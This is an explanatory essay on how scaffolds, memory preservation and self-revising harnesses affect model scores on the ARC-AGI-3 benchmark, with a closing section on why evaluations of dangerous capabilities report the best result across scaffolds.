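Public results on SWE-bench Verified come from many different scaffolds. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released ARC-AGI-3 with a much stricter policy. It kept custom scaffolds off the benchmark's official leaderboard because it wanted to measure models rather than the people who build systems around them. By September it was publishing two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 98.6%, from setups that differed only in how the scaffold handled the model's memory.

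### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games. Each shows a grid of 64×64 coloured cells, and the player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The first level of each game is easy enough to teach the basics, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so general knowledge helps little. Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation tests companies' models on 55 "semi-private" ones and keeps the other 55 for its competition.

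The score depends on how few actions a player needs. Apart from a small bonus for beating the human baseline, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines it as

level score = (actions in the human baseline / actions by the model)².

If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so longer thinking doesn't lower the score.

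The foundation says humans can solve every game, by which it means that at least two of about ten testers finished each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored only 48% on the public games.

The foundation made its rule with two kinds of scaffold in mind, those that contain knowledge of particular games and those that contain strategies for this type of game. In both cases, part of the score comes from people who have studied the benchmark. To demonstrate the first kind, the foundation released a program that replays human players' moves and, according to the paper, scores 100% on the public games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which accepts custom scaffolds, lists what is probably the same program as the "Human Intelligence Harness", with a score of 95.3%. Replaying moves doesn't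 require a language model, so the program is a no-model baseline.

### From 0% to 97.1%

The foundation also tested a more useful scaffold, which let the model write Python code to search the record of what it had seen and done. A team at Duke University developed it on three public games, and the foundation then ran it on the full public set, which the team couldn't access at the time. On a variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the scaffold and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% either way.

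The foundation concluded that success with such scaffolds on games their designers have seen doesn't carry over to new ones. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* likewise described the 97.1% as a result on a known game. But neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the team had worked with, so the scaffold worked on one unfamiliar game and failed on another.

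The team's overall result also suggests that the scaffold transferred fairly well. The community leaderboard lists its agent at a self-reported 50.2% across all 25 public games. Even if the agent had scored 100% on the three development games, it would have needed an average of (25 × 50.2 − 300)/22 = 43% on the other 22. This is evidence of transfer only if the team didn't adjust the agent after seeing those 22 games. The foundation still has a good reason to keep such results separate, because the Duke team knew what kind of game to expect and human testers didn't. But the evidence doesn't show that scaffolds help only on games their designers know.

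### What the official setup threw away

No model scored above 0.5% on the official leaderboard at launch. The leaderboard's minimal setup was still a scaffold, with a short prompt that instructed the model to reply with an action and informed it that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation later reworded this prompt to invite the model more clearly to carry information forward.

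On 29 July, OpenAI objected to two other features of the official setup. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games, reasons privately before it replies. The setup discarded that reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them. The setup also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

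OpenAI ran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens.

News coverage compared the 38.3% with the 30.16% that Claude Opus 5 had scored officially a few days earlier. The two scores came from different scaffolds and almost certainly from different games. ARC Prize's paper describes the public games as easier than the others, while its *Official Testing Policy* describes them as harder.

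Chollet accepts part of the objection. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out scaffolds made for the benchmark but allows general settings available to every customer. He acknowledges that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less fair, but considers this acceptable if the settings and costs are clear.

The foundation tested GPT-6 Astra both ways in September. Its standard scaffold lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to write. The "Provider Adapter" uses the company's own features to preserve private reasoning and compact the history. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and costs for the semi-private games:

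| Reasoning effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard scaffold | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

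The last row suggests that preserving private reasoning explains only part of the adapter's gain. With reasoning effort set to none, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still raised the score by more than 61 points. Most of that gain probably came from how the adapter handled the rest of the history.

In the standard scaffold, the model also did better with no reasoning than with low reasoning effort, possibly because a model that can't reason privately does more of its reasoning in the visible reply, which the scaffold keeps. Nobody has tested this explanation, and ARC Prize's policy is to run each condition only once.

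According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports soon compared Astra's highest score, 99.9%, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the first came from the adapter and the second from the standard scaffold. A fairer comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement in less than two months.

The choice of scaffold also affects the ranking. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports from the foundation's December results that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 81.2% in the standard scaffold and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3%. With the adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.72% for Fable, presumably also with its provider's features. The 2.3-point gap could easily be noise, but both models score close to the maximum once they can keep their history.

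### Is a model's own memory outside help?

Human testers remembered what they were thinking from one move to the next. ARC Prize says it tries to give people and AI systems the same test, and that aim makes it hard to defend a setup that erases a model's reasoning after each move. The adapter contains no information about the games. It stores what the model has produced, much as the loop in the own-steps run of the modulo-11 problem appended each token. If that loop had erased "7×5−9" before the model could use it, a wrong answer would have been poor evidence about the model's arithmetic.

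On the other hand, part of learning a game is recognising what will matter later. In the standard scaffold, the model decides what to write down. The adapter keeps the reasoning automatically, and OpenAI designed the method for summarising it, so the model has one fewer decision to make. ARC Prize also can't see the preserved reasoning, so it can't check what the model carried forward. The human testers had no scratch pad, so even the standard scaffold gives the model something they lacked.

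Preserving a model's own reasoning seems fair when testing whether it can learn a new game. The standard scaffold also tests note-taking, which matters for some uses but probably isn't what most people think of when they hear that a model failed a puzzle. Publishing both scores, as ARC Prize now does, is better than choosing one.

### Scaffolds that the model rewrites

The rule against custom scaffolds assumes that people write them. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a scaffold that lets it run code. In a maze game with guards, the model wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. People supplied the environment for running code, but the model determined which programs the game required.

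Continual Harness makes such revision a central part of the scaffold. Karten, in *Continual Harness*, describes how it works on ARC-AGI-3. As it plays, the model can save facts, write reusable Python routines called skills, and define subagents for particular jobs. A separate model call, the Refiner, regularly rereads the record of the game and revises all of these, along with the system prompt. The model's weights don't change. The design work divides roughly like this:

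| Part of the scaffold | Who writes it |
|---|---|
| Game rules in memory, skills, subagents, current strategy | Model, during the game |
| The kinds of thing it can save and the commands for saving them | People, beforehand |
| When the Refiner runs, such as after each new level | People, beforehand |
| A scale from 1 to 5 for confidence in each memory | People, beforehand |
| Limits on actions and cost | People, beforehand |

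Continual Harness scored 20.54% on the public games with Gemini 3.1 Pro and cost $774. Hermes, another scaffold that can save skills, scored 8.25% with the same model and cost $5,674. In Continual Harness, 62% of the actions came from saved skills. Hermes used 86% of its tool calls to run code but rarely saved it, so the model kept rewriting similar programs.

Karten credits the gain mainly to reusable skills and the Refiner. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate either one because the two scaffolds differ in many other ways. An ablation would rerun Continual Harness with only the Refiner switched off, or only the saved skills.

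The stopping rules also differed. Continual Harness stopped playing a game once a level took more than five times as many actions as the human baseline, while Hermes could take up to 10,000 actions. This helps explain why Hermes averaged 15.3 times the baseline on the levels it completed and Continual Harness 1.48 times. But it can explain little of the difference in score, because a level that takes more than five times the baseline earns less than 4%.

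A model that revises its own scaffold affects the score both by writing the tools and by using them. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes a larger system that includes Continual Harness but keeps its basic prompt fixed. In a talk covered by Huxiu's *YC最新判断* (2026), Karten reported that the system scored 95.5% on the public games with Claude Opus 5 and 25.7% with Terra, an OpenAI model. A hand-written strategy would stay the same when the model changed, but here a weaker model may also write itself worse tools.

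The designer can also be a different model. *Self-Harness* (2026) distinguishes scaffolds improved by engineers, by a stronger agent and by the agent that uses them. If a stronger agent improves the scaffold, the weaker agent's score partly reflects help from a model that a leaderboard might not name.

What a score shows also depends on when the model saved the rules it uses, whoever wrote the scaffold. Rules that a model discovers and saves during its first attempt at a game are evidence that it can learn. If it starts a second attempt with those rules, the second score partly reflects practice. Prime Agent can keep saved material for later sessions, so a tester should report whether its memory was empty at the start.

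### Model, system or designer

ARC Prize wants a score to reflect the model's own ability. Chollet argues that if ordinary people can solve an unfamiliar game without special preparation, a generally intelligent system should be able to as well. On this view, a scaffold designed for the benchmark hides the weakness that the test is meant to reveal. Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on TR87 with the Duke team's search tool and 0% without it, so someone who saw only the first score could conclude that the model handles new games well.

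The main difficulty is deciding what counts as part of the model. The foundation tests commercial models through their companies' interfaces, and it acknowledges in its paper that a model could be using tools behind the interface that testers can't see. The same memory system could therefore count as a scaffold when a university team builds it and as part of the model when the company runs it on its own servers. The foundation expects the best ideas to move from scaffolds into models, as it says chain of thought did before OpenAI released o1. momom2, a commenter on an online forum, compared the ban on scaffolds to banning chain of thought on ARC-AGI-1.

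Human preparation can also help a model through training, and removing the scaffold doesn't remove that help. Gemini 3 used the correct colour codes for ARC puzzles even though the prompt never mentioned them. The foundation took this as strong evidence that ARC data was well represented in the model's training.

Scaffold builders prefer to judge the whole system. Strands Agents reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in its general-purpose scaffold, which has basic tools for searching and editing files, compared with the official 30.16%, although the higher score is probably from the public games. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard. The agent saved confirmed rules and scripts in its own files, but the entry also needed compression to fit a large model onto the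 permitted hardware, and some versions used extra training. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the result. If all the parts are necessary, the model alone should not get credit for the score.

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps addresses in a notebook that he always carries. They argue that the notebook plays the same role for Otto as memory does for other people, so its contents can count among his beliefs. By this reasoning, an agent's saved notes could be part of the agent.

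In John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, from 1980, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Searle concluded that following the rules doesn't produce understanding. The "systems reply" is that the person doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of person, book and notes does. Searle answered that the person could memorise the book and still not understand. A benchmark doesn't have to settle that argument, because a system can find a route or win a game whether or not it understands anything.

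But judging only the whole system makes it impossible to distinguish learning from stored answers. The Human Intelligence Harness is also a system, and it scores 95.3% without learning any of the games. Otto's notebook suggests a better distinction than either side usually draws, because Otto relies on entries that he accepted and wrote down himself. A model's notes about a game it has just explored resemble that notebook much more than a walkthrough written by someone else does.

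The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati thinks the human often deserves the credit when repeated prompting leads a model to the right answer. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, he compares people who prompt this way with the questioners of Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to small, unintended movements by people who knew the answer. Similarly, someone who recognises a correct plan can steer a model towards it by rejecting the others.

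This explanation fits a replay of human moves well, and is a reasonable suspicion whenever designers have seen the test. It fits private games much less well. Pfungst exposed the effect by showing that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. The people who built OpenAI's memory features presumably didn't know the solutions to the semi-private games either, but GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of them. Designers can still supply a good general method without knowing the answers. MAKER's designers did this for the Towers of Hanoi, and they deserve credit for the method, but they didn't cue the model on each move.

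### Choosing what to test

A claim of general ability is best tested by running the model with its own memory, on private tasks, in a scaffold with no benchmark-specific knowledge. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% with the Provider Adapter meets these conditions reasonably well, and the 70.3% shows how much that result depends on the adapter's memory. The 100% score supports the claim that the model can learn short, unfamiliar games with fixed rules. ARC Prize doesn't treat success on the benchmark as proof of general intelligence, because the games are much simpler and less open-ended than real life.

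A buyer should test the complete product on their own tasks and include the cost. Whether the model or a search program found the answer hardly matters to a buyer, as long as the system keeps working on their tasks. Astra's 99.9% run was also cheaper than its 62.7% run, at about $342 per game compared with $475. On the community leaderboard, an agent called baseline1 has a reported score of 99.0% for $400 in total, or $16 per game, but this result comes only from the public games, and its builders could have tuned it to them. A buyer who plans to switch models later should also test that change, because Prime Agent lost about 70 points when it used Terra instead of Opus 5.

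Tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, need a different approach. Evaluators want to know the best result that a determined user could get, and such a user can choose any scaffold, add expert advice and make many attempts. In the notation for a score S from a model m, a scaffold c and a scorer j, the relevant figure is the highest one found:

best known result = max over the scaffolds tried of S(m, c, j).

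An average across scaffolds would be misleading because an attacker can choose the best one. Even the highest score is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, since someone may later build a better scaffold. If evaluators had relied on GPT-5.6 Sol's 13.3% on the public games, they would have missed the 38.3% available to any user who turned on two settings. ARC Prize's reason for excluding human strategies doesn't apply here either, because a malicious user can supply them.

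To find out how much danger the model adds, evaluators also need to know what the same user could do without it:

added capability = best result with the model − best result without it.

Recorded human solutions already score 95.3% on the public games, so a model used with the Human Intelligence Harness could add at most 4.7 points there. On a new game with no recorded solution, the same model could add almost the entire score. Evaluators therefore have to choose tasks that the user couldn't already complete, and repeat the test when better scaffolds appear, even if the model hasn't changed.
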